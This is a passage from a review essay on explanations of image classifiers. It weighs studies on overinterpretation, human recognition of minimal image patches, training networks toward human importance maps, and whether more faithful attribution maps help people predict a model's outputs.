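In Dresden, people recognised most of the segments that the network failed to classify. A network can also classify segments that people can't recognise. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, cut pictures down to a few dozen pixels and found that a network still gave its label at least 99% confidence. People who saw slightly larger sets of pixels did little better than guessing. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that show nothing meaningful. If such pixels drive the network's decisions, a faithful explanation has to show them, and people won't recognise anything in it.

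### Searching backwards for sufficient pixels

Carter and colleagues look for a sufficient input subset, a small set of pixels $S$ that meets the condition

$$f(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here $f$ is the network's score for the class it predicted for the full picture, $x_S$ is the picture with an average colour in place of everything outside $S$, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99. This is sufficiency with a pass mark. The search starts from the full picture:

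1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and compute the network's score without it.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose absence lowers the score least.
3. Repeat until the whole picture is masked, and record the order.
4. Put the pixels back, starting with the one masked last, until the score reaches $\tau$.

The search doesn't always find the smallest subset. Suppose the lighthouse has three regions and the threshold is 0.6. Masking the lantern room leaves the score at 0.9, while masking either half of the tower lowers it to 0.6, so the search removes the lantern room first. It then has to put back both halves of the tower to reach 0.6. It returns the whole tower, although the lantern room alone is half the size and would have met the threshold.

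The search takes about half a million evaluations of the network for a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture, and would take about four billion for a 299-by-299-pixel ImageNet picture. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore use a single gradient at each step to estimate the effect of masking each pixel, and then mask 100 pixels. The resulting subsets may be larger than necessary, but they still pass the threshold.

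On CIFAR-10, three networks needed on average only 22 to 26 pixels to classify an image with 99% confidence. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence. In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels that sufficed were mostly on the rim of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

Carter and colleagues compared accuracy at a fixed size by keeping the last 5% of pixels left in the search for CIFAR-10 (51 pixels) and the last 10% for ImageNet, regardless of the score. They tested the original networks on these subsets and also trained new networks only on them.

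| Network and pictures | Original network, full pictures | Original network, selected pixels | New network, selected pixels | New network, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.2% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 45.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

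On CIFAR-10, the original networks lost almost no accuracy with 95% of each picture removed, and on average they were slightly more confident than with the full picture. But when the remaining 5% was chosen at random, they did no better than guessing.

Four volunteers then tried to classify 100 of the CIFAR-10 pictures, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with half. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% on full pictures. Since the volunteers missed nearly a third of the pictures even with half the pixels visible, they were probably struggling with how the pixels were scattered as well as with what they showed. Carter and colleagues didn't test people on the ImageNet subsets, some of which may look meaningless only because they show too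 few pixels of something meaningful, such as bamboo.

### Signal in the data, or an answer passed on?

A sceptic could reply that the search exploits an accident. It selects pixels because they suffice for the original network, so that network is bound to classify them well, and nearly blank pictures are unlike the ones it was trained on. There are so many ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024 that some may trigger a class for no good reason. The subsets also transfer badly. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own subsets correctly, but another ResNet18, trained on the same pictures from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of them correctly.

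Carter and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on only the selected pixels, to test whether those pixels worked merely because of a quirk in the original network. Such a quirk should be useless to a new network, which can classify unseen pictures only if the pixels are related to the classes in the same way in the training and test pictures. The new networks did almost as well with the selected pixels as the original networks did with full pictures, so Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels carry real statistical signal. In that case the explanation may be perfectly faithful, and the fault lies in the data, which allow such shortcuts, or in the network that uses them. They therefore distrust attribution methods that favour sensible-looking explanations, because such explanations can persuade users that a network works as intended when it doesn't.

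The argument has a gap, because the choice of pixels can reveal the label, as it did with L2X. The search kept the pixels that best supported a prediction made from the whole picture, and a new network can learn to infer that prediction from their positions and colours. This seems to have happened in the published results, where ResNet20 reached 92.5% accuracy when trained on full pictures but 94.9% when trained on the 5% subsets selected by a ResNet18. A subset can't contain more information about the class than the whole picture, so the extra accuracy very probably came from ResNet18's selection. Across all six pairings of different networks, accuracy depended much more on which network selected the pixels than on which one learned from them.

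Random pixels can't pass on an answer in this way, so the last column of the table is the cleaner evidence. Hooker and colleagues had already found on ImageNet that scattered pixels carry a lot of real signal. It is uncertain how much more signal the selected pixels carry.

One part of the counterexample doesn't depend on retraining. The original networks never trained on masked pictures, yet they give these few pixels a confidence of 99%, so the pixels suffice for those networks. It is harder to tell whether the same pixels drove the decision when the whole picture was visible, because many different subsets suffice for the same picture. When Carter and colleagues changed how the search broke ties, ResNet20's pixels moved from the bottom border towards the centre. The gradient version of the search found other pixels, closer to the edges.

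Carter and colleagues tried two remedies and judged them by the size of the subsets, reasoning that people recognise larger ones more easily. Averaging the outputs of five ResNet18s raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% and made the subsets larger, presumably because the average is high only when a subset contains evidence for several of the networks. Randomly deleting 20% of the pixels in each picture, during training and testing, also enlarged the subsets. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on normal pictures by one percentage point but raised it on blurred and otherwise damaged ones from 75.1% to 80.4%. A network trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to its input still overinterpreted. No one checked whether people recognised the larger subsets. Carter and colleagues regard better training data as the real solution.

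### Guessing the label without seeing the object

People may be able to guess how a network labels an image that looks meaningless. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with fooling images, which an algorithm had evolved until a network classified them as familiar objects. In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such images, each with the network's label and a random one, and guessed which label the network had given. They were right 74% of the time. When the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel", 91% of people still picked the first choice more often than chance.

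The hardest images looked like coloured television static. Participants saw eight of them at once, with a label and five photographs of the object it names, and chose the image that the machine had given that label. Here 81% of people agreed with the machine more often than chance, though this is the share of people who beat chance, not the share of answers that were correct. Chance was one in eight, so if each person matched every label once, two correct answers were enough to beat it, and about 26% of people would do so by guessing. The actual share was far higher, and for six of the eight images the label that people chose most often was also the machine's.

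The result is compatible with Carter and colleagues' test, in which people also beat chance, scoring 19.2% where chance was 10%. Carter and colleagues think colour helped, since blue pixels suggest an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. People can guess a label from colour without recognising the object. For example, someone can prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob without seeing a bagel in it. Someone who knows that a network labels patches of sky "traffic light" can also predict that label from a few blue pixels that contain no traffic light.

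Zhou and Firestone tested whether people had to think about how machines see in order to choose the machine's label. They showed the 48 patterned images to new participants, asked "What is this?" and had them pick one of the 48 labels, without asking them to think like a machine. 90% of these participants agreed with the machine more often than chance, compared with 88% of those who had been asked to guess its label. People were evidently not relying on a theory of how machines see. But they had to pick some label, so the experiment doesn't show that they recognised anything. Zhou and Firestone also didn't repeat it with the static. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, they conclude cautiously that people and machines share features that both prioritise "or can prioritize".

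Even this may overstate the agreement between people and networks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed data from a prominent study of this kind and ran five new experiments. They found that the agreement was much weaker and more variable, and that it depended on which images the experimenters chose. They found no agreement for images made by some well-known methods. However, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that even slight changes designed to mislead networks can affect what people see. Networks and people seem to share some weak cues, but this falls far short of people being able to recognise what a network identifies with 99% confidence.

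### Patches that people recognise

Ullman, Assif, Fetaya and Harari (2016) started instead with people. They cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until more than half of their participants could no longer name the object. The last version that people recognised is called a minimal recognisable patch, and the recognition gap is the drop in recognition rate between this patch and the next reduced version. The gap averaged 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for computer vision systems on the same patches. They concluded that people use features that are critical for recognition and that the systems lacked.

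Funke and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, object that the procedure favours this result. The experimenters picked each pair of patches because people's recognition dropped sharply between them, which guaranteed a gap for people but not for a network. Funke and colleagues therefore ran the same search with the network BagNet-33 in place of the participants, shrinking each picture until the score for the correct class fell below 0.5. The network's gap on the resulting patches was 0.99. For a picture of a pair of glasses, the score dropped from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step.

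The two gaps measure slightly different things, since people's gap is based on the share of many people and the network's on a single network's score, which can jump from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The objection still stands, and an earlier study by Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) supports it. When they had a machine select the fragile patches, the network's gap was fairly high and people's was low. Both people and networks can manage with very little, and both fail abruptly when they lose it, but they need different things, and Funke and colleagues agree on this. This matters for explanations because a minimal patch for the network is generally not one for people, whoever selects it.

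Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, extended the method to video. They used 36 short clips of actions such as closing, washing or pouring, filmed by people wearing cameras in their kitchens. They cropped each clip to four overlapping quarters, then cropped those the same way, for up to seven rounds. More than 3,000 people typed what they saw. A clip counted as minimal if at least half of its viewers recognised the action but fewer than half recognised it in any one of its four smaller crops.

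One step below the minimal clip, people's accuracy fell by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action. A current video model's confidence changed much less, from a rise of 2 points for "close" to a fall of 19 points for "turn on". People had selected these clips, so Funke and colleagues' objection applies in full. Some of the small changes may also be misleading. For "serve", the model's average change was 0.00 points with a standard deviation of 0.01, probably because its confidence was near zero from the start and could hardly fall. If so, the network doesn't recognise these clips, although people do.

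Individual clips are more informative than the averages. In one clip of someone putting something down, the model's confidence was 39% on the minimal crop. The next smaller crop showed less than 2% of the object and 29% of the hand, and people no longer recognised the action, but the model's confidence rose to 56%. In another clip, the model's answer changed from "put" to "close" when a crop kept nearly all of the object and most of the hand but removed 96% of the other objects in the kitchen. The model answered correctly on a different crop of the same clip, which kept only 3% of the object and 0.6% of the hand but 79% of the surroundings.

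Unlike the CIFAR-10 pixels, these crops are compact pieces of ordinary video, so a scattered mask can't explain why people have difficulty with them. The crops also suggest that the model uses the object's surroundings. When people failed after a further crop, the visible share of the object had dropped by 24 points on average. For the model, the drop was almost the same whether its answer stayed right (13.7 points) or became wrong (14.4 points). The model's errors were correlated with the loss of the surroundings, but the crops removed several things at once, so this doesn't prove that the surroundings were decisive in each case.

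### Training a network towards human importance maps

If a network uses different parts of a picture than people do, researchers can try to change the network. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, using maps from ClickMe, an online game in which players uncovered the parts of a picture they thought most important for recognising the object. The game covered 196,499 ImageNet pictures. A network had to recognise the object from the parts players uncovered, so the maps may partly reflect what helps a network.

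Fel and colleagues compared these maps with the plain gradient maps of 84 networks. They divided each correlation by 0.66, the correlation between the maps from two halves of the players, so a score of 100% would mean that a network's maps match people's maps as well as people's maps match each other. The highest score was 38%. The most accurate network, with 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%. Only half of the networks scored higher than an average human map, mostly highlighting the centre, that was used unchanged for every picture.

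Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the loss that the network minimises during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_{i} \Big\| \big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+ \Big\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The network's gradient map is $g$ and the human map is $\phi$. At each level $i$, $P_i$ makes a smaller, blurrier copy of each map, so the maps have to match in outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign keeps only the positive values, which mark the important areas. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_j$ small. The first term is left out for pictures without a human map.

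For a vision transformer, similarity to the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. Two older convolutional networks also improved on both measures. For a fourth network, EfficientNetB0, similarity rose substantially but accuracy hardly improved.

The loss rewards human-looking gradient maps, so a network might learn to produce them while classifying pictures much as before. A further experiment by Fel and colleagues makes this less likely. They uncovered between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in 200 pictures, and 199 people had 550 milliseconds to say whether each showed an animal. The harmonised transformer's accuracy grew with the visible share in much the same way as people's did, although nothing in its training required this. An ordinary transformer needed more of the picture, so harmonisation had changed the network's behaviour as well as its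 maps. There is no test of whether people recognise segments from a harmonised network more easily than segments from an ordinary one, which would bear most directly on the correspondence claim.

### Are more accurate networks less like people?

Across Fel and colleagues' 84 networks, similarity to people fell as accuracy rose beyond a certain point. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports the same pattern on three measures. Two test how well a network's internal activity predicts the responses of neurons in a part of the monkey brain that handles object recognition, and the third uses the ClickMe maps. On one of the neural measures, predictions improved as networks approached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse as accuracy rose further. A network from 2023 that outperformed people on ImageNet predicted the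 neurons' responses no better than a small one from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues suspect that the most accurate networks exploit backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. ImageNet's labels contain errors, and Fel and colleagues point out that some recent gains in accuracy may come from shortcuts in the dataset. Linsley and Serre worked on both papers, so the two are not independent. The similarity figures also depend on the attribution method. With smoothed gradients, the best network in the 2025 comparison explained about half of the variance in the human maps.

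A comparison of behaviour avoids attribution maps altogether. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including recent commercial ones that answer in text. In one task, the models named the objects in 80 black silhouettes, and Athreya and Malladi checked whether they failed on the same silhouettes as ten people had. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

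$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the model and a person are both right or both wrong. Suppose a model names 90% of the silhouettes correctly and people name 75% correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 70\%$ of the silhouettes. If they actually agree on 79%, $\kappa = (0.79 - 0.70) / (1 - 0.70) = 0.3$.

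Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people. Thirty of these shared fewer errors with people than people share with each other, typically reaching 78% of that level. The other four, all commercial models, matched that level, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The estimates are rough because there were only 80 silhouettes, and a model that resembles people on this task might not on one about grouping colours. But the four models show that a model can be highly accurate and still make errors similar to people's. Something in their training, which the companies haven't published, produced both results. This fits with the harmonizer, which also raised accuracy and similarity together. A model may fail on the same silhouettes as people while using different parts of them, so we don't know whether explanations of these models would be easier to recognise.

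### A gap in the network or in the explanation

In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) considers two reasons why attribution maps help people so little in difficult cases. The networks may differ too much from people, or the maps may reveal too little, because they show which parts of an input influenced the network but not what it detected there.

Much of the gap comes from the networks themselves. For the CIFAR-10 subsets and the kitchen clips, the researchers ran the network on the reduced picture and recorded its score, so these results don't depend on an attribution map that might be wrong. Harmonising changed the network but not the attribution method, and the maps became much more like the human ones. Where a network relies on things that people can't use, only different training or data can help.

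But the choice of explanation can widen the gap between what is enough for the network and what people can recognise. A search for the fewest possible pixels discards everything the network can do without, including the connected areas that people need. The full photograph is also sufficient, and anyone can recognise it. Between the full photograph and 51 scattered pixels, there may be many sets of pixels on which the network is just as confident, and an explanation method has to choose among them. Some are probably compact and easy to recognise.

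Choosing the most recognisable segment is reasonable if the network uses it, but it can hide overinterpretation. Suppose a network is 95% confident of "giant panda" when it sees only the animal's face, and also when it sees only the bamboo. A method that prefers recognisable parts will show the face, and users won't learn that the bamboo is enough. Removing one part at a time wouldn't expose the problem, as with the photograph of two lighthouses. Finding it requires showing the network each part alone, and the explanation should then include both.

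## Do more faithful explanations help people predict the model?

People can recognise what a segment shows without learning anything about the network. If an explanation shows the lantern room, people can tell that the picture is of a lighthouse, but they could tell that from the photograph too. The segment doesn't show them whether the network will get the next lighthouse right or call a church tower a lighthouse. Recognition and prediction can even require different segments. For the classifier that detected wolves by the snow around them, a patch of snow is useless for recognising a wolf but very useful for predicting the label "wolf", and the reverse is true of the animal's face.

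In a forward simulation test, people study some of the model's decisions together with explanations, then predict its output for new inputs. If they beat chance and could rely only on the explanations, they must have learned something about how the model decides. It is hard to make people rely only on the explanations when the inputs are photographs, because anyone who assumes that a classifier is fairly accurate can predict "lighthouse" for a photograph of a lighthouse without any explanation.

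### An experiment that varied only fidelity

Baer and colleagues therefore used abstract curves, which nobody has prior knowledge of. Earlier experiments had compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones and measured how well people did a task with an AI's help, which also depends on how much they trust the AI. Baer and colleagues wanted instead to vary fidelity in steps and measure people's understanding.

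Each curve had 200 points and was a random walk with one peak or valley, 30 points long, added at a random place. The simulated AI labelled the curve "A" if the added feature was a peak and "B" if it was a valley. The random walk produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly tell without help which one determined the label.

To help participants, Baer and colleagues laid a heat map over the curve. For one group, the highlighted region coincided with the feature. For the other three, they shifted it to one side so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature. They kept the colours, smoothness and noise level the same. The map showed where to look but not whether the feature was a peak or a valley, and the feature's location was unrelated to the class, so the map couldn't reveal the answer as L2X's single pixel did.

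Each of the 200 participants saw maps of only one level. They predicted the AI's label for 20 training curves, with feedback after each, and then for 20 test curves, with maps but no feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the feature | People | Mean accuracy in the test | Standard deviation | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
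| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For each drop in overlap, Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points, which is two more errors in 20 trials. When overlap dropped from 100% to 85%, the estimated fall in accuracy was 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so they could neither confirm a fall nor rule out one of 10 points. From 85% to 70% overlap, accuracy clearly fell, by 8.1 points. From 70% to 55%, the difference was 1.9 points, and they could rule out a fall of 10.

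Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make no difference. But accuracy may simply decline steadily until it reaches chance, which also fits the data. It fell by about the same amount in each of the first two steps, and the second drop reached significance partly because scores varied less in the lower groups. At 70% overlap, people were only 4.4 points above guessing, so accuracy had to level off there whether or not people tolerate small errors.

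### Some people learned the rule and others didn't

With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, a score that someone guessing would reach about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others stayed near chance. If the other 28 averaged exactly 50%, the successful 23 must have averaged 92% to produce the overall average. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Poorer maps therefore reduced the number of people who could predict the model, and didn't just lower everyone's score slightly.

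Even when the maps were perfect, only 14 of 51 people could name the rule. Of these 14, 12 were among the 23 high scorers. Of the other 11 high scorers, 9 described a wrong pattern, such as a trend, and 2 described none. These 11 may have learned to respond to the shape under the highlighted region without being able to put it into words, and a few sentences about an abstract curve are a noisy measure of what people learned. But 23 people across the four groups wrote only about the heat map, for instance that the AI focused on the hot areas, and never mentioned the curve. They may have struggled with the format of the explanation, which more faithful maps would not fix.

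People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with perfect maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% agreed, although hardly anyone in those groups could predict the AI. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy at .28 to .43 when the maps were perfect, and mostly close to zero otherwise. People therefore can't reliably tell that an explanation is unfaithful by whether they feel they understand the AI.

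Accuracy collapsed at 55% overlap, where the map's region had moved by 13.5 of the feature's 30 points but still just included the feature's middle. Someone who already knew the rule could perhaps have found the right peak near the region's edge. But the participants had to learn the rule from the same shifted maps, and Baer and colleagues can't say whether accuracy fell because these maps contained too little information or because they drew attention to the wrong place. One could train people with perfect maps and test them with shifted ones. If they still did well, poor maps would mainly hinder learning.

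The experiment's findings apply less broadly than its title suggests. Baer and colleagues simulated the AI, so they did not test any explanation method on a real network. They defined correctness by the position of one connected region, whereas a real attribution map may scatter its highlights, miss one of two relevant parts or favour edges. Every group saw a map, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor map was worse than none.

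People can also see the rule once they know where to look, unlike the scattered CIFAR-10 pixels that are enough for a network to classify an image but mean nothing to people. The experiment shows that more faithful explanations can improve people's understanding of a model when its reasons are ones people can understand.

### Comparing real explanation methods

Most other researchers have scored existing methods and checked whether those with better scores helped people more. Colin, Fel and colleagues' 2022 study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used the task most similar to Baer and colleagues'. It recruited 1,150 people online and used three pairs of classes: wolves and huskies, with a classifier trained to rely on the background; two families of leaves that laypeople can't tell apart by shape; and kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which a ResNet50 often confused.

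Participants saw five pictures with the network's label and an explanation, then predicted the label for seven new pictures. They did this three times. The new pictures had no explanations, because a map that leaked the label would let people score well without understanding the network. The study therefore measured whether people had learned a rule they could apply unaided, whereas Baer and colleagues' participants always had a map.

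The measure of success, utility, compares people who trained with explanations with others who trained on the pictures and labels alone:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}$$

After the first session with Grad-CAM, people predicted the wolf classifier's label correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% without explanations, a ratio of 1.39. The table combines all three sessions. The control was a map of the parts of a picture that catch the eye, computed without the network.

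| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad reliably helped people predict the model with the wolves. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so with the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. The plain gradient was joint last for the wolves but joint first for the leaves, so no single fidelity score for a method could have predicted its usefulness in both tasks.

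Colin and colleagues measured fidelity with deletion, which removes the most important pixels first. They found only a weak relation between fidelity and utility, and if anything it was negative, since some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. The fidelity scores also didn't explain the failure on foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect, as Fel later did in the doctoral thesis, that the maps show which parts of an image affect the network's output but not which features of those parts matter. Knowing that the ears matter doesn't help much if both kinds of fox have ears and the network responds to some detail of their shape. In support, they report that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, that correlation pools three data sets, and all methods scored high on similarity for the foxes, so it may partly reflect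 differences between the fox data set and the other two.

Baer and colleagues' result fits the same idea. Most people didn't work out what to look for, even though the study's perfect maps showed them exactly where to look.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Each of the 166 participants, all graduates in information technology, saw one method and estimated how accurate an image classifier was for particular classes and which pictures it would classify correctly. Grad-CAM helped them most, but Guided Backpropagation had the best computed scores, which covered fidelity and three other properties. Participants' trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the methods. Some scores were associated with participants' understanding, though often in a direction that Kares and colleagues found counterintuitive.

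A third study, Biessmann and Refiano (2021), *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, is often grouped with these, although it tested recognition rather than prediction of the model. As in the guessing game of Lu and colleagues, the picture was revealed gradually. 62 people judged whether a partly masked face was happy or angry as the share of visible pixels grew from 5% to 60%. People did best with Guided Backpropagation, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network, and then the plain gradient. When the network classified the same masked faces, no method was consistently best, and sometimes the plain gradient was. The full title calls the two kinds of measure "not correlated", but Biessmann and Refiano compared rankings and report no coefficient. If the network's scores barely differ between methods, they provide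 little basis for a ranking to compare with people's.

### Scores that don't measure fidelity

Other studies that researchers cite against the correspondence claim measured something else. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople to decide whether a network's label for a picture was right. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw a heat map or three similar training pictures. Across the correctly classified pictures, the researchers correlated people's accuracy on each picture with three scores for its heat map. The correlations were .15 to .22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. They were between −.12 and .07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for a second method on both sets of pictures.

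All three scores measure how well the highlighted area matches a box that a person drew around the object. Baer and colleagues also measured overlap, but with the region that determined the label by construction. In a photograph, the network may rely on something outside the box. The wolf classifier relied on snow, so a faithful map of it would score badly. The coefficients therefore concern something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

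Nguyen and colleagues also showed one group heat maps from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier. Over a mix of ordinary and manipulated ImageNet pictures, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for people who saw Grad-CAM maps and 72.4% for people who saw no map. People did about as well with maps unrelated to the network as with maps computed from it, though neither kind made much difference on these pictures.

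The second method, Extremal Perturbation, searches directly for small areas of a picture that maximise the network's score for its label, so it should have very high sufficiency. On dog breeds, people who saw its maps were right 56.7% of the time, significantly less often than people who saw no map (61.7%). Nguyen and colleagues note that heat maps of dogs often highlighted only part of the body, and that on manipulated pictures explanations tended to make people accept the network's mistakes.

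*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) reports a set of experiments with 950 participants. People saw a picture with four heat maps, each for a different class, without the names of the classes. One task was to choose the class the network had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM heat maps for photographs of birds, people were right 69.2% of the time when the network's prediction was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong.

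People did worse with BagNet, a network whose heat maps are faithful by construction. BagNet computes a map of evidence for each class, adds up the values in each map and predicts the class with the largest sum, so the map with the most red and the least blue usually belongs to the predicted class. Yet people were right in only 50.4% of cases when BagNet was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps for its top classes look alike to the human eye. Grad-CAM and BagNet explained different networks, so the difference in results may not be due to the explanation methods alone. Still, BagNet's maps contained the full answer, and people struggled to read it. Kim and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between people's choices and how well the Grad-CAM maps located the object, but locating the object is not a measure of faithfulness.

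The mismatch found with heat maps also occurs with counterfactual explanations. These name a change to the input that would change the model's output, for example that the model would classify a mushroom as edible if it smelled different. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 such explanations for models of mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven standard scores, such as how many features change and by how much. The correlations were generally weak and differed between the data sets, and combining more scores didn't predict the ratings more reliably.

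With 25 to 30 explanations per data set, Liedeker and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about .5 or more. They accept this because a score meant to replace human judgement should correlate with it at least that well. A larger problem for the correspondence claim is that fidelity hardly varied. The researchers ran the model on every counterfactual and kept only those that changed its output, so all 85 were true of the model. One score, the share of the most important features that the explanation changed, came close to measuring fidelity. The study also collected ratings and did not ask people to make predictions.

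### Why a correlation near zero is weak evidence

Suppose fidelity helps people exactly as much as it did in Baer and colleagues' experiment. Would a comparison of real methods detect it?

People's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points as overlap fell from 100% to 55%, or 0.37 points for every point of overlap. At that rate, two methods that differ by 5 points of overlap would differ by about 1.8 points in people's accuracy. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 18 points, so a researcher would need roughly 1,200 people per method to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Colin and colleagues had about 30 per method for each task. The expected difference is even smaller if both methods are below 70% overlap. Nobody knows where existing methods fall on this scale, because the overlap can't be computed without knowing the network's true reasons.

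The number of methods matters as much as the number of people. With six methods, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −.81 to .81, so the true relation could be strong in either direction. With three methods, the usual formula gives no interval.

Errors in the two measures also shrink a correlation. If $R_F$ and $R_H$ are the shares of the variation in the fidelity score and the human result that reflect what they are meant to measure, then

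$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_F R_H}$$

If the true correlation were .6 and the shares were .4 and .5, the observed correlation would be .27. These shares are invented, but a low share is plausible for deletion scores because they depend strongly on what replaces the deleted parts. Colin and colleagues used only deletion, and Kares and colleagues note that different scores for the same property can diverge.

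Colin and colleagues and Kares and colleagues both found that methods with better fidelity scores sometimes helped people less, which small samples and noisy measures can't easily explain. The look of the maps could explain it, because it changes with the method. Grad-CAM produces smooth patches, while Guided Backpropagation produces thin outlines. Suppose every tenth of fidelity adds 3 points to people's accuracy and a scattered map lowers it by 9. A scattered map with a fidelity of 0.8 then does no better than a smooth one with 0.5, and at 0.7 it does worse, even though fidelity helps with both kinds of map. In Colin and colleagues' wolf task, methods with simpler maps, as measured by how well a computer can compress them, were more useful, which gives this explanation some support.

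Finally, people can often do the task without the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues' participants frequently judged a label correctly when the heat map missed the object, presumably because they could see what the picture showed. The more people rely on the picture itself, the less the map's properties can affect their answers. Colin and colleagues reduced this problem by making sure the network misclassified half of the pictures of wolves and foxes, so that recognizing the animal didn't help people predict the network's answer.

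The comparisons would probably have produced much the same results whether or not real methods with higher fidelity help people, but none of this shows that they do help.

### When heat maps change what people can do

If heat maps make no difference in a task, a faithful map can't help more than an unfaithful one. To find out when maps matter, *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications, all of which applied real attribution methods to real networks. Müller also led the Dresden experiments. Heat maps sometimes improved performance, but null effects and harmful effects were both common.

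Maps helped more often when the task was about the AI, such as predicting its output or finding a bias, than when people had to classify pictures with its help. In tasks about the AI, maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong. This makes sense if people expect the AI to be correct by default, since a map can then improve only their predictions of its errors. In tasks about the picture, maps usually helped only when the AI was right. A map for a correct label directs people to good evidence, but a map for a wrong label may lead them to accept that label. In the bird experiments of Kim and colleagues, people who saw one Grad-CAM explanation at a time believed 72.4% of the network's correct predictions and 67.2% of its incorrect ones.

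Factors related to the explanation itself, including the quality of the map, had surprisingly little influence in Müller's review. If fidelity mattered a great deal within the range of existing methods, the choice of method should have mattered more. This is probably the best evidence against a large practical effect, because it doesn't rest on one study's deletion scores. Still, the 68 studies differ in their tasks, pictures and comparison groups, which can hide a moderate effect. The review also excluded simulated explanations, and therefore any experiment designed like that of Baer and colleagues.

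### How both results could be true

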